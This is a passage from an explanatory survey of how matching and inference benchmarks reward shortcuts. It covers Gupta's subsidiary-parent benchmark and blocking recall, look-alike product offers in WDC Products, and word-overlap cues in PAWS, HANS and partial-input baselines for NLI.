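To fix the benchmark, Gupta replaced these negatives with pairs of a subsidiary and a parent from another family. Every pair, positive or negative, now contains one subsidiary and one parent, so a missing address no longer marks a pair as positive. Any benchmark for a relation between two kinds of object can have this problem. Negatives that people or programs write can also contain clues to their label, as some false image captions do.

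Gupta attributes the F1 of 0.88 to the missing addresses in one passage of the paper and to the share of positives in another. Always answering yes would give 0.88 only if 79% of the pairs were positive, so the missing addresses are a more likely explanation. In the current test set, about 20% of the positives without a shared word have addresses on both sides. If the early version was similar, a rule that accepted every pair with a missing address would have accepted the other 80% of these positives and no negatives, for an F1 of 0.89.

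Gupta then tested whether addresses, phone numbers and trading names help without the name shortcut. Only 822 test pairs (7.5%) could be used, because both companies need to have these details. For pairs whose names share no word, a model using only these details had an F1 of 0.599, compared with 0.594 for always answering yes and 0.312 for a model using only names. Even a perfect address comparison would help little, because only 10% of the true pairs in this group share an address.

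The repair also seems to have left a weaker clue in the opposite direction, because pairs with details on both sides are more likely to be positive. Among the pairs without a shared word, 42.2% of those with details on both sides are positive, compared with 16.9% of the whole group. Accepting every such pair would find about 20% of the group's links, four times as many as MiniLM finds. The clue may exist because a large parent that itself sells to the government appears in many positive pairs but fewer negative ones. Gupta's own comparison avoids the clue because all 822 pairs have details on both sides. A model trained on the full benchmark could still exploit it, unless each parent appeared as often in the negatives as in the positives.

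### Links that never reach a matcher

All the recall figures above apply only to records that have already been paired for comparison. The full list of recipients and parents has 114,230 entities, which makes about 6.5 billion possible pairs, so a working system would use blocking to select a small fraction of them.

Gupta tried seven ways of selecting candidates:

| Selects pairs with | Candidate pairs | All links kept | Links without a shared word kept |
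|---|---|---|---|
| A distinctive word in common | 1.5 million | 68.7% | 0.0% |
| The same first distinctive word | 0.6 million | 52.9% | 0.0% |
| A four-letter fragment in common | 9.0 million | 71.4% | 2.8% |
| Names close together in alphabetical order | 2.2 million | 71.2% | 2.1% |
| Names that sound alike | 0.4 million | 61.3% | 0.3% |
| The same ZIP code or city | 0.1 million | 1.9% | 2.4% |
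| Similar MiniLM vectors | 1.8 million | 72.5% | 2.9% |
| Any of the above | 13.1 million | 76.2% | 6.8% |

The two zeros follow from the definition of the group, as Gupta acknowledges. The other rows are real measurements but hardly better. Combined, all seven methods miss 93.2% of the 3,222 links without a shared word, or about 3,000.

Using all seven methods instead of shared words alone gains 6.8 points on the hard group and, according to Gupta, means checking 8.5 times as many pairs. Gupta gives the gain as 2.95 points, but that is the gain from adding the ZIP code and MiniLM methods to the five that use spelling or sound, which requires only 10% more candidates. These two methods therefore gain more per added candidate than the paper suggests, although they still miss almost all matching pairs.

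The paper's main conclusion is that the process fails at candidate selection, not at matching, but the results show that it fails at both. Better matching can't recover a pair that blocking has discarded, and the matchers that Gupta tested would reject at least 95% of these links if they received them.

Another of Gupta's experiments joined matching records into complete families, so that a link from A to B and another from B to C put all three in one family. With blocking, the program reconstructed 30 of 181 test families exactly. Without blocking, it could compare every pair, and its F1 on pairs rose from 0.322 to 0.394, but it reconstructed only 27 families. The extra candidates included false matches, and a single false match can merge two families. A difference of three families is too small to show that blocking helps, but there is no sign that removing blocking solves the problem of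 reconstructing families.

Both steps seem to need evidence from outside the two records. Gupta proposes searching ownership filings for candidates but did not build such a system. The tests left out large language models, whose training data may cover well-publicised acquisitions such as L3Harris's purchase of Aerojet Rocketdyne. The low scores therefore apply to methods that compare names and addresses, and a matcher that uses outside information could do much better.

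### Checking the links against company filings

Because this group is defined by its lack of shared words, methods that look for shared words fail on it by definition. But it was not certain in advance that letter fragments, MiniLM and addresses would also fail, or that nearly a quarter of the links would fall into this group.

That last figure would mean little if most of these links were registry errors, so Gupta checked them against Exhibit 21, the list of subsidiaries that a company files with its annual report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The check covered 160 filings, mostly from the largest families. Exhibit 21 is separate from the supplier registry, so an error in one should not appear in the other.

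To see how often a name would turn up by accident, Gupta repeated the check with the wrong documents:

| Names | Document searched | Links checked | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | The parent's Exhibit 21 | 172 | 95.9% |
| Shared word | The parent's Exhibit 21 | 609 | 90.0% |
| No shared word | The parent's Exhibit 21 | 794 | 64.2% |
| No shared word | A random other company's Exhibit 21 | 15,795 | 0.16% |
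| No shared word | A different document from the parent's filing | 244 | 0.41% |
| No shared word | Another company's Exhibit 21 of similar length | 794 | 5.79% |

Gupta emphasises the two controls that are below 0.5% and agree closely. The third control is stricter because a long list gives more chances for an accidental match. Even if 5.79% of the unlisted companies matched by accident, about 62% of the links would still be genuine entries in the parent's list. Most of the links without a shared word are therefore real, at least in these families.

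The unconfirmed 36% may still be correct. The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) lets a company leave out subsidiaries that would not be significant even when taken together. It also lets a company give a number instead of names for wholly owned subsidiaries in the same line of business, such as chain stores. Breaking these rules seems to be less common. *Strategic Subsidiary Disclosure* (Dyreng, Hoopes and colleagues, 2020) compared the lists with confidential tax data on foreign subsidiaries and found few omissions overall, though more for subsidiaries in tax havens.

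Links with a shared word were confirmed more often (90.0%), possibly because the registry has fewer errors for them. But a subsidiary that carries the parent's name may also be easier to match by accident, because that name tends to appear throughout the parent's list. Gupta reports no controls for this group.

### Disagreement within the registry

Gupta describes the parent field as self-reported, but a validation service also verifies the hierarchies of companies in SAM.gov, according to GSA's *Unique Entity ID (SAM) Stakeholder Forum Questions* (2022). The Treasury's website for the contract data adds no independent check of the parent field. It relies on validation within SAM.gov and the other source systems, according to *About the Data* (2025).

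The government publishes the registrations in two forms, a bulk archive and a service for looking up individual companies, and the two often disagree about a company's parent. Gupta found 248 companies for which both gave a parent other than the company itself. The two sources gave the same parent identifier for 64.9% of these companies and the same parent name for 73.8%. For 18.5%, the two parents' names had no distinctive word in common. Some companies had changed owners between the two records, some registrations had not been updated after a completed acquisition, and others were wrong.

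Some errors affect whole families. For example, the archive lists a moving company as the parent of 103 waste-management entities. Gupta tried to find such cases with a rule that flagged families whose members shared a word missing from the parent's name. The rule also flagged Arctic Slope Regional Corporation, whose subsidiaries are genuine, and a strict version would have removed Berkshire Hathaway. Gupta instead inspected 28 large families by hand and excluded eight. About 85% of the links removed this way were between names with no shared word, so this group, the hardest to match, depends most on Gupta's judgement. Gupta did not inspect the smaller families this way, and some of the links that the matchers missed there may not be real.

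## Product matching as the share of look-alike pairs rises

Most of the tests so far compare two conditions, such as a dataset with hardly any namesakes and one full of them. For offers from online shops, researchers have built a series of tests in which 20%, 50% or 80% of the products have close look-alikes. They can then measure how quickly a matcher's score falls as that share rises and compare this with the effect of other difficulties.

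### Two caps with almost the same title

Pulsone, Shraga and Goren (2026), in *BEACON*, give three pairs of real offers. The last column below shows how many of the distinct words in the two titles appear in both.

| First title | Second title | Same product | Shared words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap New Era NY Yankees 39Thirty Cap | Cap New Era NY Yankees MLB 9Fifty Cap | no | 5 of 8 |
| TP LINK 20000mAh Power Bank | Power Bank TP-LINK TL-PB20000 | yes | 2 of 7 |
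| Kingston ValueRAM 4 GB DDR4-2400 | Kingston SO-DIMM DDR4 4Gb2400MHz (KVR24S17S6/4) | yes | 1 of 9 |

39Thirty and 9Fifty are New Era's names for two styles of cap, so a single word shows that the offers are for different products. A matcher that accepts pairs with enough words in common would accept the two caps as a match before it accepted either of the true matches. Price is little help, because shops often charge different amounts for the same product.

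The evidence that decides whether two products match is usually in their titles, so a matcher has to compare titles closely. In the knowledge graphs with same-name negatives, by contrast, the deciding evidence is outside the name.

### Older datasets that one cut-off can solve

In *A Critical Re-evaluation of Benchmark Datasets for (Deep) Learning-Based Matching Algorithms*, Papadakis, Christen and Kirielle (2023) examined 13 datasets that researchers commonly use to compare trained matchers. They wanted to see how well a simple rule that accepts every pair above a certain similarity would perform.

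For each pair, they collected the words in all fields of the two records. If the records have a and b different words and share s of them, the two similarity scores are

Jaccard = s / (a + b − s) and cosine = s / √(ab).

They then tried every cut-off from 0.01 to 0.99 and called the highest F1 the degree of linearity. It exceeded 0.8 with both formulas on six datasets, which cover research papers, beers and restaurants.

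Papadakis and colleagues also ran trained matchers. They considered a dataset challenging only if complex matchers beat the simple rules by more than five points of F1 and the best matcher still fell more than five points short of a perfect score. Only four datasets met both conditions, and all four contain consumer products: Abt–Buy, Amazon–Google and two versions of Walmart–Amazon. On the restaurant data, a cut-off on shared words alone gave an F1 of 1.0.

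Part of the reason is that the old datasets contain too many obvious negatives. In the old dataset for matching papers between the DBLP and ACM databases, 18% of the pairs are positive. When Papadakis and colleagues selected candidate pairs from the same records with DeepBlocker, a neural blocking program, 95% were positive. Whoever built the old dataset must have added many pairs that any sensible system would rule out, but the old datasets come with no record of how their pairs were chosen.

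To build replacements, Papadakis and colleagues ran DeepBlocker on eight pairs of sources with complete answer keys. They set it to keep about 90% of the true matches with as few candidates as possible, split the candidates at random into training, validation and test sets, and measured the difficulty again. Four of the eight resulting datasets passed every check. Three of those contain products, and the fourth draws on TMDB and TVDB, which are databases of films and television.

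| Sources | Positives, old | Best simple rule, old | Best matcher, old | Positives, new | Best simple rule, new | Best matcher, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abt–Buy | 10.7% | 0.49 | 0.89 | 2.9% | 0.54 | 0.91 |
| Amazon–Google | 10.2% | 0.54 | 0.75 | 7.4% | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Walmart–Amazon | 9.4% | 0.68 | 0.85 | 1.8% | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| TMDB–TVDB | – | – | – | 13.0% | 0.61 | 0.79 |

The new versions have documented origins, but three of the four come from sources whose old versions were already hard. Their negatives are also probably no harder than the old ones. A matcher with a precision and recall of 0.85 on the old Walmart–Amazon data wrongly accepts about 1.6% of the negatives. At the same error rates, its F1 on the new data would be 0.63, because positives are rarer there. The best matcher scored 0.72, so the new negatives seem to be easier on average. To measure the effect of look-alikes,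 a test has to keep the share of positives constant.

### How WDC Products varies the look-alikes

*WDC Products* (Peeters, Der and Bizer, 2023) did this with offers from 3,259 online shops. Many shops add product identifiers to their web pages, such as the number under a barcode, so the researchers could automatically group offers with the same identifier as one product. In a sample of 600 pairs, two experts judged about 4% of the resulting labels to be wrong.

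The benchmark uses "corner case" for both hard negatives, such as the two caps, and hard positives, such as the two Kingston offers. Primpeli and Bizer (2020) argued that a dataset's difficulty depends on such pairs as well as on whether its records are neat tables or free text.

Each test set covers 500 products. For the 80% level, Peeters and colleagues repeatedly picked a product at random and added the four products with the most similar titles, until they had 400. They drew the other 100 at random. To get hard positives, they chose matching offers for most products from the least similar fifth of possible pairs.

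Each search for look-alikes used one of four similarity measures, chosen at random. Three compare words, and the fourth compares vectors from a small language model. If every search had used the same measure, the test would have been unfairly hard for matchers based on that measure and might have been easy for matchers based on another.

Three things vary independently:

- The share of products with look-alikes is 20%, 50% or 80%.
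- The share of test products that are missing from the training data is 0%, 50% or 100%.
- The training set has 2,500, 6,000 or about 19,500 pairs.

Every test set has 500 positive and 4,000 negative pairs, so the always-yes floor is 0.20 throughout.

The percentages count products, not pairs. At every level, each offer is paired with the three most similar offers for other products in the set and with one random offer. Three-quarters of the negatives are therefore the closest available, even at the 20% level, and the levels differ in how similar those negatives are. Even the easiest level is too hard for a matcher that relies on overall similarity. Magellan, which learns from similarity scores, had an F1 of only 0.37 at the 20% level and 0.31 at the 80% level, with 6,000 training pairs and no unseen products.

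### Look-alikes and unseen products

The table shows F1 for two of the neural matchers, both trained on 6,000 pairs. Ditto takes the two offers as a single input. R-SupCon first learns to represent offers for the same product as nearby vectors. Both are built on RoBERTa, a variant of BERT.

| Products with look-alikes | Ditto, all seen | Ditto, half unseen | Ditto, all unseen | R-SupCon, all seen | R-SupCon, half unseen | R-SupCon, all unseen |
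|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.834 | 0.784 | 0.763 | 0.875 | 0.732 | 0.635 |
| 50% | 0.792 | 0.752 | 0.702 | 0.819 | 0.687 | 0.572 |
| 80% | 0.741 | 0.728 | 0.695 | 0.800 | 0.672 | 0.531 |

When all test products were seen in training, raising the share of look-alike pairs from 20% to 80% lowers the two matchers' scores by similar amounts, nine points for Ditto and seven for R-SupCon. With the share kept at 20%, replacing all the test products with unseen ones lowers Ditto's score by seven points and R-SupCon's by 24. R-SupCon scores higher than Ditto on the seen products but lower on the unseen ones. Peeters and colleagues explain that R-SupCon's groups of vectors fit the products it was trained on and are little use for others.

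Ditto's nine-point drop comes from declines in both precision and recall. Between the 20% and 80% levels, its false matches rise from about 85 to 159 of the 4,000 negatives, and its missed matches rise from about 81 to 112 of the 500 positives. The look-alikes account for more of the drop than the hard positives.

Ditto and R-SupCon seem to have lost points on the unseen products because they had learned about particular products, rather than because the unseen products were harder. The unseen products come from a different part of the collection, where each product has only two to six offers, but they were no harder for a model with no training on the benchmark. Pulsone and colleagues ran Llama 3.1, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, at the 50% level. Its F1 was 0.575 on the seen products, 0.595 on the half-seen set and 0.625 on the unseen products.

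### Do language models still lose points?

In *Beyond Scale and Generation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested larger models at the 20% and 80% levels, with 6,000 training pairs and only unseen products in the test. They used Qwen3, a family of open models, as a bi-encoder, which turns each offer into a vector separately; a cross-encoder, which reads both offers together and gives a score; and a generative matcher, which reads both and writes yes or no.

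| Matcher | F1 at 20% | F1 at 80% | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-encoder, 8 billion parameters | 0.762 | 0.694 | 6.8 |
| Cross-encoder, 0.6 billion | 0.848 | 0.770 | 7.8 |
| Cross-encoder, 8 billion | 0.887 | 0.832 | 5.5 |
| Generative, 8 billion | 0.889 | 0.839 | 5.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, no training on the task | 0.873 | 0.822 | 5.1 |

Scores are much higher than in 2023, but they still drop as the share of look-alikes rises. The best model's F1 at the 80% level is higher than Ditto's at the 20% level. Between those levels, the best model loses five points and Ditto loses seven. However, the best model's gap to a perfect score grows by 45%, from 11 to 16 points, compared with 29% for Ditto. Look-alikes account for a larger share of the remaining errors as models improve.

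Some of those errors may come from wrong labels. If 2% of the 4,000 negatives were really matches, the test would count 80 of a perfect matcher's correct answers as false matches, and the matcher's F1 could not exceed 0.93. The 4% estimate covers positives and negatives together, so it is unclear how much wrong labels lower the best models' scores.

Pulsone and colleagues' BEACON trains a separate RoBERTa matcher for each product category and fills gaps in its training data with pairs from other categories. With half the products unseen and up to 10,000 training pairs per category, its F1 fell from 0.803 at the 20% level to 0.763 at the next and 0.729 at the 80% level. Averaged over ten training-set sizes, it led the next-best method by about four points at the first two levels but by only two at the 80% level, so testing only at the 20% level would overstate its advantage on hard data. Pulsone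 and colleagues suspect the lead shrinks because look-alikes blur the category boundaries that BEACON uses to choose its extra pairs.

They also suggest that language models may handle look-alikes better, because Jellyfish, a version of Llama 3.1 trained on data-processing tasks, scored slightly higher at 50% than at 20% (0.691 against 0.682). The evidence is weak, because Jellyfish fell to 0.638 at 80%, and Llama's score fell at every step, from 0.645 to 0.595 to 0.571.

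The University of Mannheim's *Billiger.de Products* repeats the design with 13,730 offers from a German price-comparison site and adds English translations. The trained matchers again did considerably worse on difficult variants and unseen products. They also lost about ten points when one offer was in German and the other in English. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was not trained on the task, lost almost nothing on mixed languages and had the best results in every combination. It therefore seems to depend less on shared words.

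### When the test has more namesakes than the training data

In WDC Products, the training data get harder along with the test data. Zhang and colleagues found that this isn't true of Semi-Rel, a set of film records in which only 0.5% of the training negatives have identical titles, compared with 28.7% of the test negatives. A matcher can therefore learn from the training data that a shared title means a match.

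Larger models more often mistook same-title negatives for matches. The cross-encoder's precision was 0.969 with 0.6 billion parameters and 0.764 with 8 billion, while recall stayed near 0.99. The larger model's results also varied widely between training runs. When Zhang and colleagues redistributed the pairs so that about 6% of the negatives in each part of the dataset shared a title, models of every size reached an F1 of about 0.98. This added only about 40 same-title negatives to the training data, but it also made the test easier by removing most of the same-title negatives from the test set.

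However, Zhang and colleagues' example of a same-title negative gives reason to doubt the labels. Both records are for *From Time to Time*, directed by Julian Fellowes. Zhang and colleagues write that the years and running times differ, but the running times are the same ("95 minutes" and "1 hr. 35 min."). The years are 2012 and 2009, and the 2012 record has a price, so it may describe a later disc of the same film. If there are many such pairs, some of the larger models' errors were reasonable answers, and the models learned the dataset's rule about years from the redistributed data.

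### A stress test, not a forecast

The 80% level has a different mix of products from the one a matcher would meet in daily use, because Peeters and colleagues searched millions of offers for groups of near-identical products. A matcher's score at this level shows how it performs when many products look alike, and shouldn't be read as an estimate of its accuracy on a shop's catalogue.

Even a test with more look-alike pairs than occur in the field can overstate a matcher's F1 if it also has a larger share of matches. At the 20% level with seen products, Ditto finds 84% of the positives and accepts 2.1% of the negatives. If only 2% of the candidate pairs were positive, as in the new Walmart–Amazon data, the same error rates would give an F1 of 0.58. That is well below the 0.74 it gets at the 80% level, where 11% of the pairs are positive.

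Complete systems, which have to find the candidates as well as judge them, score low. In *Real-World End-to-End Product Entity Resolution* (2026), the best systems for Amazon–Google used Google's Gemma models and reached an F1 of 0.53 with a recall of about 0.79. This implies a precision of about 0.40, so most of the proposed matches were wrong. The best matcher that Papadakis and colleagues ran on the ready-made pairs from the same sources had an F1 of 0.75. For Amazon–Walmart, systems that used a cross-encoder reached an F1 of only about 0.17. *SC-Block* (2023) builds a test for complete systems around the 80% level of WDC Products, so that they have to find the hard pairs too.

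Stress results are still useful for comparing matchers, because easy pairs don't separate good ones from mediocre ones. For this reason, *Entity Matching using Large Language Models* (2023) chose its datasets partly for their corner cases. It also required at least 150 matches in each test, because scores based on fewer are unstable; the old beer dataset has 14. Hard pairs also make good training data. When Zhang and colleagues trained matchers on one dataset and tested them on others, the WDC Products sets were among the best to train on.

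To predict how a matcher will do on their own data, users need separate error rates for look-alikes and ordinary pairs, which a single F1 from any of the three levels doesn't provide. They can then label a sample of their candidate pairs, count the positives and the look-alikes, and weight the error rates accordingly.

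## Sentences that share their words but not their meaning

Paraphrase identification means deciding whether two sentences have the same meaning. Shared words play much the same role in this task as shared names do in entity matching. "Flights from New York to Florida" means the same as "Flights to Florida from NYC", but not the same as "Flights from Florida to New York", even though the first and last phrases use exactly the same words.

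Quora Question Pairs, a widely used paraphrase dataset, contains about 400,000 pairs of questions. Only about 1,000 pairs have the same words in a different order, and 80% of these are paraphrases. Training on this data therefore does little to teach a model that word order matters. *PAWS: Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) introduced a dataset in which nearly all pairs share their words, whether or not they are paraphrases.

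### Making pairs with the same words

Zhang, Baldridge and He used a program to swap words within sentences from Quora and Wikipedia. The program tags every word with its part of speech and every name with its type, such as person or location. It then refills each position with a word or phrase from the same sentence that has the same tag. New York and Florida can swap places, but neither can replace "flights". A language model scores the candidates, and the program keeps the best one if it sounds nearly as natural as the original. Only about 3% of the candidates passed this stage.

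Swapping usually changes the meaning. Human raters judged 67% of the swapped Quora pairs and 88% of the swapped Wikipedia pairs to be non-paraphrases. To get more paraphrase pairs, the researchers translated Wikipedia sentences into German and back. This can move "in 1953" from the end of a sentence to the beginning, or turn "formed" into "founded". They kept back-translations that had nearly the same words as the original, and raters judged 95% of these pairs to be paraphrases.

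To balance the labels, the researchers also paired swapped sentences with back-translations of the originals. Most of these pairs are negatives, so back-translated sentences appear in both classes and traces of machine translation are a weaker clue to the label.

People checked the swapped sentences for grammar and sense without seeing the originals, and accepted or corrected 88% of them. Five raters then judged whether each pair was a paraphrase, and the experiments used only pairs on which at least four agreed. PAWS has 108,463 pairs, 12,665 of them from Quora.

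### Why the scores fell below chance

The table shows accuracy for four of the six models that Zhang and colleagues tested. BiLSTM reads each sentence in order, and DIIN compares every word in one sentence with every word in the other.

| Model | Ordinary Quora pairs | PAWS pairs from Quora | The same PAWS pairs, after training on PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words (ignores order) | 83.2% | 29.0% | 30.0% |
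| BiLSTM | 86.3% | 34.8% | 57.6% |
| DIIN | 89.2% | 32.8% | 83.8% |
| BERT | 90.5% | 33.5% | 85.0% |

*Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues, 2021) reports almost the same gap for BERT. The text gives 91.3% on Quora and 32.2% on PAWS, while the results table gives averages of 90.9% and 34.5%.

The models did worse than random guessing, which would be right half the time, because they had learned to call two sentences paraphrases whenever they share their words. That rule usually holds in the training data and usually fails in the test. Among pairs that share their words, about 80% are paraphrases in the ordinary Quora data but only 31.3% are in the Quora part of PAWS, and a model that always follows the rule would have exactly those accuracies.

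BERT's accuracy of 33.5% is close to the 31.3% expected from following this rule on every PAWS pair. If BERT followed the rule on a share f of the pairs and got the others right, its accuracy would be 0.313f + (1 − f), which equals 33.5% when f is about 0.97.

A different decision threshold would hardly have helped BERT on PAWS. Zhang and colleagues also report the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises precision across all thresholds. BERT's scores gave an area of 0.351, and random scores would give about 0.31. Qwen's scores on names in Malayalam script were low but mostly in the right order, unlike BERT's on PAWS.

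### Inference between sentences

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis, meaning that the hypothesis must be true if the premise is. Unlike a match, entailment can hold in one direction only, but word overlap is a shortcut here too. In 2,419 of the roughly 393,000 training pairs in MNLI, a standard dataset, every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. The premise entails the hypothesis in 89% of those pairs.

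In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models learn three rules from such data. They generated HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a test with 30,000 pairs, from templates for sentences that follow or break each rule. The premise entails the hypothesis in half of the pairs. The table gives BERT's accuracy after training on MNLI.

| Rule: a premise entails any hypothesis that is… | Example where the rule fails | Accuracy, entailed | Accuracy, not entailed |
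|---|---|---|---|
| made of its words (lexical overlap) | The doctor was paid by the actor / The doctor paid the actor | 0.95 | 0.16 |
| an unbroken run of its words (subsequence) | The doctor near the actor danced / The actor danced | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| a complete grammatical unit within it (constituent) | If the artist slept, the actor ran / The artist slept | 0.98 | 0.16 |

BERT's accuracy was 0.84 on MNLI but averaged 0.55 on HANS. The separate columns show that BERT answered "entailed" almost every time rather than guessing. Three older models showed the same pattern, with accuracies of 0.11 or less on the pairs that break the rules.

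The sentences are somewhat hard for people too, but people make different mistakes. Paid online workers were right 75% of the time when the premise entailed the hypothesis and 77% of the time when it didn't. Three linguists averaged 97%.

### Baselines that use half of each item

A cue can also appear in just one of the two sentences. Researchers look for such cues with partial-input baselines, which are models trained and tested on only part of each item. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier to choose among entailment, contradiction and neutral from the hypothesis alone. Its accuracy was 67.0% on SNLI, a dataset based on photo captions, and about 53% on MNLI. Always choosing the most common label would give about 35%.

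The cues came from the online workers who wrote the hypotheses. For each premise, they wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Many used the same tricks, such as adding "nobody" or "never" to make a sentence false, or adding a purpose to make it uncertain. Language models also leave such cues when they write hypotheses, according to *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024).

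A high score for a partial-input baseline proves that a model could solve much of the dataset without doing the task, but not that a model given both sentences works that way. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, rewrote premises to test whether models do. For an SNLI hypothesis about a girl riding her ox in a desert, they moved the scene in the premise from a green field to the Sahara, which changed the right answer from contradiction to entailment.

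The edited items came from examples that a hypothesis-only or bag-of-words model had got right, so a model relying on the same cues would tend to repeat its old answer and be wrong. RoBERTa, trained on the unedited data with both sentences, got about 73% of the 300 edited SNLI items right, so it was clearly using the premise. But it got 91% on the ordinary test, and only 42% on edited items where the answer changed from neutral to entailment. The cues may well have caused some of these errors, although the edited items could also be harder for other reasons.

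*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) applies a similar test to AI judges that look for the error in a record of an agent's work. It moves a cue within the record but leaves the error in place, so any change in a judge's answer comes from the cue.

A low score for a partial-input baseline is weak evidence that a dataset is sound. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, showed this by adding a code letter to each premise and hypothesis. The letters A and B together meant entailment, A and F contradiction, and A and D neutral. They chose further combinations so that neither letter was informative alone. A model limited to one sentence can't use the code, but a model that sees both can get every answer right from the letters.

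Real data contain weaker cues of the same kind. When Feng and colleagues gave a hypothesis-only model one extra word, the last noun of the premise, its accuracy on SNLI rose from 70.1% to 74.6%. The extra word was often useless to a person. For instance, adding "camera" led the model to correctly label the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" a contradiction, probably because people in photo captions tend to smile at cameras.

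A hypothesis-only baseline also can't detect word overlap, because it doesn't use the premise. Detecting overlap takes a baseline that uses both sentences but ignores word order, much as a name-only matcher uses the names from both records and ignores the other fields. *SEA-NLI* (2026), an inference benchmark about Southeast Asian cultures, includes such a baseline, which predicts entailment when overlap is highest, contradiction when it is moderate and neutral when it is lowest. Its F1 was 0.570 on the unfiltered data and 0.397 on the benchmark's hard set, so overlap was still a strong cue in newly written data until the researchers filtered it.

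### Newer language models

Developers of large language models rarely report scores on these tests. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) found that the GPT-3 paper was the only major release paper to include any inference benchmark. The study also tested Llama 3.1 and Mistral models, without chat training, on HANS and similar tests. The models did poorly when given only the question, but much better when also given a few worked examples.

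In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested chat models on HANS, including GPT-4 and a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, both now long out of date. On pairs where the premise doesn't entail the hypothesis, GPT-4's accuracy was 100% for lexical overlap, 73.5% for subsequences and 80% for constituents. Llama 2's was 42.2%, 6.0% and 0.8%.

Worked examples could also increase a model's reliance on the shortcut. Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-Turbo three ordinary examples from MNLI. On the lexical-overlap pairs, its accuracy rose from 69.5% to 93.3% when the premise entailed the hypothesis and fell from 83.8% to 38.7% when it didn't. The examples seem to have made the model more likely to answer "entailed" without making it better at distinguishing entailed pairs from the rest.

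The best recent evidence comes from *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026), which tested eight language models on new items. The premises come mainly from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026, so the models can't have memorised the answers. The hypotheses in 168 items follow MNLI's style, including its cues, while those in another 148 avoid the best-known hypothesis-only cues. The models scored 98–100% on the MNLI-style items and 93–98% on the others, so they can draw these inferences without those cues.

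The models could still use the cues when other information was missing. After the researchers deleted all nouns, the models kept 50–75% of their above-chance accuracy on the MNLI-style items and 37–57% on the cue-free ones. When seven of the models received only the nouns and verbs, without words such as "not" and "never", they did better on the cue-free items (62–74%) than on the MNLI-style ones (42–59%).

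These results don't show how current models would do on PAWS or HANS, because the new items were not designed to make word overlap misleading. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tended to do worse on inference pairs with less word overlap. The models may have relied on overlap as a shortcut, or those pairs may be harder.

### What training on the hard examples teaches

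BERT gained more than 51 points on PAWS from about 12,000 PAWS training pairs, and its accuracy on ordinary Quora pairs stayed at 90.5%. The bag-of-words model learned almost nothing from PAWS, so BERT must have learned to use word order in some way, though it is harder to establish whether it learned to compare meanings. HELEA's retriever, which could already use triples, gained only 2.8 points from same-name negatives.

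McCoy and colleagues investigated this with HANS. When they added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the MNLI training data, BERT scored 1.00 on every part of the test. But the new pairs came from the same 30 sentence types as the test, so they ran five more experiments, each with six types left out of training. These are some of the results for the omitted types:

| Omitted sentence type | Right answer | Trained on MNLI only | Trained on MNLI and other HANS types |
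|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | not entailed | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| "Probably the artists saw the authors" | not entailed | 0.08 | 0.84 |
| "The athlete who the judges saw …" / "The judges saw the athlete" | entailed | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| Passive, roles kept | entailed | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Passive, roles reversed | not entailed | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Average accuracy on the omitted types rose from 0.55 to 0.64. It rose from 0.12 to 0.56 where the premise doesn't entail the hypothesis, but fell from 0.97 to 0.73 where it does.

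The passives show how a narrower cue can replace the old one. When McCoy and colleagues left entailed passives out of the training data but kept passives with reversed roles, BERT rejected every entailed passive in the test. When they left out the passives with reversed roles instead, BERT accepted every role-reversed passive in the test. It seems to have learned one answer for passive sentences rather than how to work out who did what.

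BERT also improved on a test with different vocabulary and sentence structure, which used comparisons such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog". On pairs with high word overlap but no entailment, its accuracy rose from 0.28 to 0.73 for short sentences, but only from 0.26 to 0.33 for long ones. Most HANS sentences are short, which McCoy and colleagues think explains the difference.

In PAWS, a little over half of the gain carries over between Quora and Wikipedia. The table shows DIIN's area under the precision–recall curve.

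| Training data | PAWS from Quora | PAWS from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Quora pairs | 0.324 | 0.460 |
| With PAWS pairs from Quora added | 0.778 | 0.705 |
| With PAWS pairs from Wikipedia added | 0.585 | 0.929 |
| With both added | 0.870 | 0.934 |

Both parts use the same swapping program, however, so some of the transfer could come from a cue specific to PAWS. A model might learn that swapping two names always changes a sentence's meaning, which is false for "Anna married Ben" and "Ben married Anna". PAWS contains few such exceptions, partly because the researchers removed nearly all pairs that only reorder a list. They also excluded pairs from their experiments when raters did not clearly agree, such as a question about why 20th-century music is so different from 21st-century music and the same question with the centuries reversed.

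Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues avoided this problem by using hard examples from the ordinary Quora data. They trained a bag-of-words model and collected the pairs it never got right, or got right and later got wrong. In the full data, paraphrases have much higher word overlap than non-paraphrases, but in these 71,116 pairs the overlap is about equal. They trained BERT normally, then again on these pairs alone. Its accuracy rose from 34.5% to 48.8% on PAWS and fell by about two points on Quora. BERT had seen no PAWS pairs, so it can't have learned a cue specific to them. But always answering no would score about 69% on PAWS, so most of the problem remained.

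Methods that search for cues automatically have also had partial success. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that one such method raised BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed overlap pairs in HANS from 9.5% to 54.3%. The result varied by ±18.9 points across three training runs.

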